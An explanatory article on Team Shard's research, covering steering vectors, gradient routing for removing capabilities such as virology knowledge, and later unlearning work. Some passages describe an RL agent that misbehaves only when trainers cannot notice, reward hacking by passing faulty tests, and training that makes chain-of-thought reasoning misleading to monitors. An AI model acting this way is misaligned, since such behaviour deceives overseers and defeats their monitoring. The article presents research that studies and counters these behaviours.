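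### Did steering hold up?

In his January 2024 post on the Llama work, Turner wrote that he hoped and expected the technique would work as well on frontier models. He later added a note to that sentence saying he had been wrong.

He had tested the hope himself at Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Gemini, Google's main family of models. The vectors helped on an early version of Gemini 1.5, but prompting improved so much on the next version that the vectors no longer beat it, so the project ended. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford researchers, gave a broader comparison on Google's smaller Gemma models, in which prompting steered best and finetuning came second.

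These results count heavily against activation addition for everyday control of chatbots, because a developer who can get the same behaviour by prompting has little reason to choose a layer and a coefficient. The results count less against it as a research tool. If adding a direction reliably changes a model's behaviour, the model must be using something like that direction, which a prompt alone cannot show. The cheese vector had already helped in this way by leading the team to the channels that track the cheese.

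### What did early posting gain and risk?

The clearest benefit of posting early came from a commenter on the maze post. The post had used four distances to predict the mouse's choice, and one had the opposite effect from what the team expected. The commenter warned that when distances like these are correlated, even the direction of an effect can be misleading. The team tested this, concluded in April that the odd result was probably a statistical artefact, and based the paper's main analysis on the other three distances. Posting early also put Turner's forecast on record before the results for language models were available.

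The main risk was that striking examples would spread before anyone had measured how typical they were. The team first called its method "algebraic value editing", which implies that the edits change a model's values. By the August paper, it had switched to the more neutral "activation addition". Turner wrote in the maze post that Team Shard ran quick experiments first and had little patience for literature reviews. The team found the cheese vector quickly this way, but much of the careful comparison with other methods came later.

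Posting also drew Turner into arguments. In the comments on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, he said he would edit the post to stop singling out one critic, because no single comment thread captured their disagreement well and many others had also disagreed with him about the method. Later in 2024 he moved his writing from LessWrong to a personal site, though he has since cross-posted some work to the forum. On the site he adds later assessments to old posts, including the admission about frontier models, and asks readers to email him their thoughts. Email would have been a poor substitute for the public discussion that improved the maze analysis, so cross-posting matters for the research as well as for its audience.

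## What did gradient routing and the later projects add?

Steering changes how a finished model behaves. In summer 2024, Team Shard's mentees tried to intervene earlier, by controlling which part of a network learns what during training. If everything a model learns about viruses ends up in one known part of the network, a developer can delete that part afterwards. In his talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) gave the example of a model trained to help with machine learning research, which might also learn human psychology because that helps it predict text. He wanted the model's help with research without the knowledge it could use to game its users.

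### How does gradient routing work?

A network learns by changing its parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The gradient shows, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation.

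Gradient routing adds a mask to this backward pass. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, define it with a formula that applies to each step of the calculation and each piece of data:

**routed gradient at a step = sum, over the later steps that use its result, of (mask weight × routed gradient at the later step × effect of this step on the later one)**

The user chooses the mask weights. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and a weight of 0 blocks the gradient. The mask doesn't change the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, so every part of the network still contributes.

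Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts a + b. Its loss is the squared error, and each training step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from each parameter. Both parameters start at 1, so the model predicts 2. The right answer for a virology example is 4, so each parameter's gradient is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4. Ordinary training would raise both to 1.4, but a mask of 0 for a and 1 for b raises only b. A general example, with a right answer of 3, gets the opposite mask.

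| Step | a | b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After the virology example | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| After the general example | 1.12 | 1.4 | 2.52 |
| After deleting b | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

Deleting b removes what the model learned from the virology example. But it also moves the prediction further from 3, the right answer for the general example, because the model used b there too. The team had the same problem in real networks and partly fixed it with a little more training on general data.

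### Why not just filter the data?

Gradient routing is meant for cases where the labels miss some of the virology data. If a developer can label all of it, leaving it out of training is simpler. Cloud and colleagues found that routing the labelled examples tends to localise related unlabelled material too, an effect they call absorption. They suggest that the labelled data first builds useful features in the chosen region, and that these features then help the network predict the unlabelled data, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

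In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single position in its activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed. Adding one number at that position made the model write about California, whereas activation addition changes every number at a layer. The word list is fairly weak evidence of absorption because language models tend to represent related words similarly anyway. Experiments with missing labels test the idea more directly.

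### What did the experiments find?

The simplest experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to encode pictures of handwritten digits as 32 numbers. The team routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate decoder on only the second half of the numbers. This decoder could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The split was not trivial, because an ordinary autoencoder trained on only half the digits can still encode the others well. The split also required a strong penalty on large activations, which can make the network less accurate.

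The team next tried to remove a capability from a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The goal was to make it bad at stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the total, and keep it good at the rest. The method, Expand, Route, Ablate, has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train the model from scratch, reducing or even reversing learning in the original neurons of those layers on selected words from the labelled forest stories.
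3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering did, even after the team retrained the model on 64 forest stories. DEMix, a method that trains a separate sub-network on labelled forest stories, failed unless every forest story had a label. It did not use the forest sub-network to predict unlabelled stories, so the main sub-network learned about forests from them. This contrast supports the proposed explanation of absorption.

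When the labels were complete, data filtering was the most robust to retraining. Retraining undid most of the effect of RMU, a standard method for unlearning after training. But after the team corrected for the general damage to its own model, gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU.

#### The virology test

In the largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "COVID", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers relevant to bioweapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the damage was general. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on web text, followed by 20 steps on two of the biology papers. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from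 the measurement barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the comparison was unfair because the model had recovered on web text using varied examples, but had seen the same two biology papers over and over. The team agreed and retrained the model on its original training mix, which included some of the biology papers. The loss on web text returned almost to its original level, while the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above its original level, a smaller effect than in the first test.

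#### Training an agent with few labels

In the last experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a five-by-five grid with two goal squares, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go only to the diamond, but the trainers could identify only some of the squares it reached. The agent could see which squares they could identify, so it could learn to avoid the ghost only when the trainers would notice.

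The team gave the network two sub-networks, one for each goal. When the trainers could identify the square, training updated only the matching sub-network. In other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the team switched off the ghost sub-network. With labels for 5% of squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer and the trainers could not identify it.

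In its post, the team linked this result to shard theory and suggested that trainers might let "bad shards" form and delete them later. But the experiment does not test the theory, because the team chose the two goals in advance and built a sub-network for each. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that the grid is very simple and that, in general, an agent may not behave coherently after such a deletion.

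### What did it cost?

The main drawback was that the model performed worse on everything else. In the children's stories, it got worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and the more data the team routed, the worse it got. The method also needed careful tuning, which might be too expensive for large models. The team thought that if the whole approach failed, the most likely reason would be that it cost too much to compete with ordinary training. One reader was unsure whether such methods could cost less than ten times as much as ordinary training. Another noted that earlier attempts at modular training had never caught on because a single shared network always worked better.

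In reply, a team member blamed much of the damage on the team's choice to mask the gradients of activations, which also changes how earlier layers learn. Masking the gradients of chosen parameters instead lets the rest of the network learn normally. Another reply gave a 40% chance that modest changes would make the method much more stable and less damaging, and said that scaling it up would otherwise be pointless.

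### How did the team run the project?

Four mentees, Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Evžen Wybitul and Joseph Miller, wrote the gradient routing paper with Turner, who was the fifth author. All four mentees are credited as core contributors. Before the team invented gradient routing, Edmund Mills had built ways to control how a network represents digits. Bryce Woodworth of MATS helped the team plan and work together.

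Neel Nanda gave the team feedback and funding. Manifund, a site that lets selected donors make grants, lists $16,047 from him for four MATS scholars to scale up a promising new method before ICLR, a machine learning conference. The entry doesn't name the scholars, but its description fits this team, and the team thanks Nanda in the paper for funding through the site. The team later called the money critical for the virology results in a progress report on Manifund.

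Cloud and colleagues posted the preprint on 6 October 2024 and a revised version on 29 November. The LessWrong post, also called *Gradient Routing* (2024), followed on 6 December. In 2023, the posts had come first, but this time the objection to the virology test came two months after the preprint. Conference reviewers had seen the work by then, but their reviews don't fully replace public comments.

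The team revised the paper during ICLR's review and resubmitted it to ICML, another leading conference. The resubmission suggests ICLR did not publish it. In July 2025, the preprint's listing still included no conference, so the paper may never have been formally published.

Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler also wrote a research agenda, *Selective modularity*, and advised two projects based on it, initially without pay. They propose two improvements: masking parameters instead of activations, and sometimes training the model with the removable part switched off, so that deleting it later does less harm. More ambitiously, they propose training a model to exploit flaws in its reward, confining that tendency to one region and then deleting that region. They also warn that some capabilities may be too entangled to separate.

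### Did the method hold up?

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. Igor Shilov led the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme, but Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler were co-authors, so it was not an independent test. The method sets aside a small part of every layer. Examples labelled as unwanted can change only that part, which is switched off while the model trains on examples labelled as safe. Unlabelled examples train the whole network.

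Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words and word pieces). After the researchers deleted the part of the network set aside for Spanish, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The share of Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The unlabelled Spanish also produced larger relative updates in the part set aside for it, as the absorption explanation predicts.

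They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, the model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. It took 350 training steps to relearn biology, compared with 50 after RMU and 350 after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Part of this resistance may be due to the model being weaker overall, because in a comparison that adjusted for this, its later relearning resembled that of a model with a looser filter. Matching an ordinary model's general performance took about 5 or 6% more compute, far below the factor of ten the reader feared, though the models were tiny compared with commercial ones.

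*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to several removable parts. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and Cloud is again a co-author. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. A developer can then keep the module for a trusted biosecurity lab and delete it for everyone else. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas data filtering would need 16 runs.

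To measure how much ability a model has lost, Roland and colleagues ask how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. A score of 1 means the model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training. On children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general topics and 0.95 on the special topics it kept, compared with 0.96 on both for data filtering. On one deleted topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Neither method brings the score near zero because even a model that has never seen a topic can predict much of its text from general knowledge.

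A model with 800 million parameters gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deletion set larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size, but they were still better at the deleted subject than smaller models that had undergone deletion.

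LoRA, a common way to add small trainable parts to a finished model, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM did better when several modules were switched on together and when half the data had no labels. In the second case it also beat data filtering, so absorption is again the best reason to use this approach. According to AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, the paper was a spotlight at ICML 2026, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so. The tests measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether someone could use them to cause harm.

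### What did the other cohorts work on?

According to MATS, Andrew Mack developed a way to find steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance in winter 2023–24, before gradient routing. The method searches for changes to an early layer that have a large effect on later ones, and it uncovered hidden abilities and ways around safety training.

The winter 2025 cohort shared gradient routing's goal of making removed capabilities hard to retrain, but removed them after the original training. Goldman-Wetzler had already led unsuccessful attempts to make Expand, Route, Ablate work on finished models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* starts with ordinary unlearning, which mostly suppresses a capability and leaves the underlying machinery in place. The team then used distillation, training a new network with random starting parameters to copy the unlearned model's outputs. These outputs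 no longer show the capability, so the new network has little chance to learn it. Retraining the capability proved much harder in the new network than in the unlearned model. Training a second network is expensive, but AI companies already distil some models before release and could add an unlearning step first. Turner and Cloud list the paper as a spotlight at NeurIPS 2025.

In summer 2025, Ariana Azarbal and others worked on recontextualization, which addresses rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour, such as passing a faulty test without solving the task. The model first answers under instructions that discourage the behaviour. It then trains on those answers as if the instructions had allowed the behaviour, so it learns to avoid it even when instructions allow it. Like gradient routing in the grid experiment, recontextualization changes what the model learns from an imperfect reward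 without changing the reward itself.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, from the same cohort, is about the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. The team found two ways that this reasoning can become misleading even when developers penalise only bad answers. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training rewards it indirectly. The team's two remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor, with equal or better task performance, in two of three settings.

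Kane and Jo Jiao's winter 2026 project also limits which parameters training can change, but it does so to expose a model's behaviour rather than to make a capability removable.
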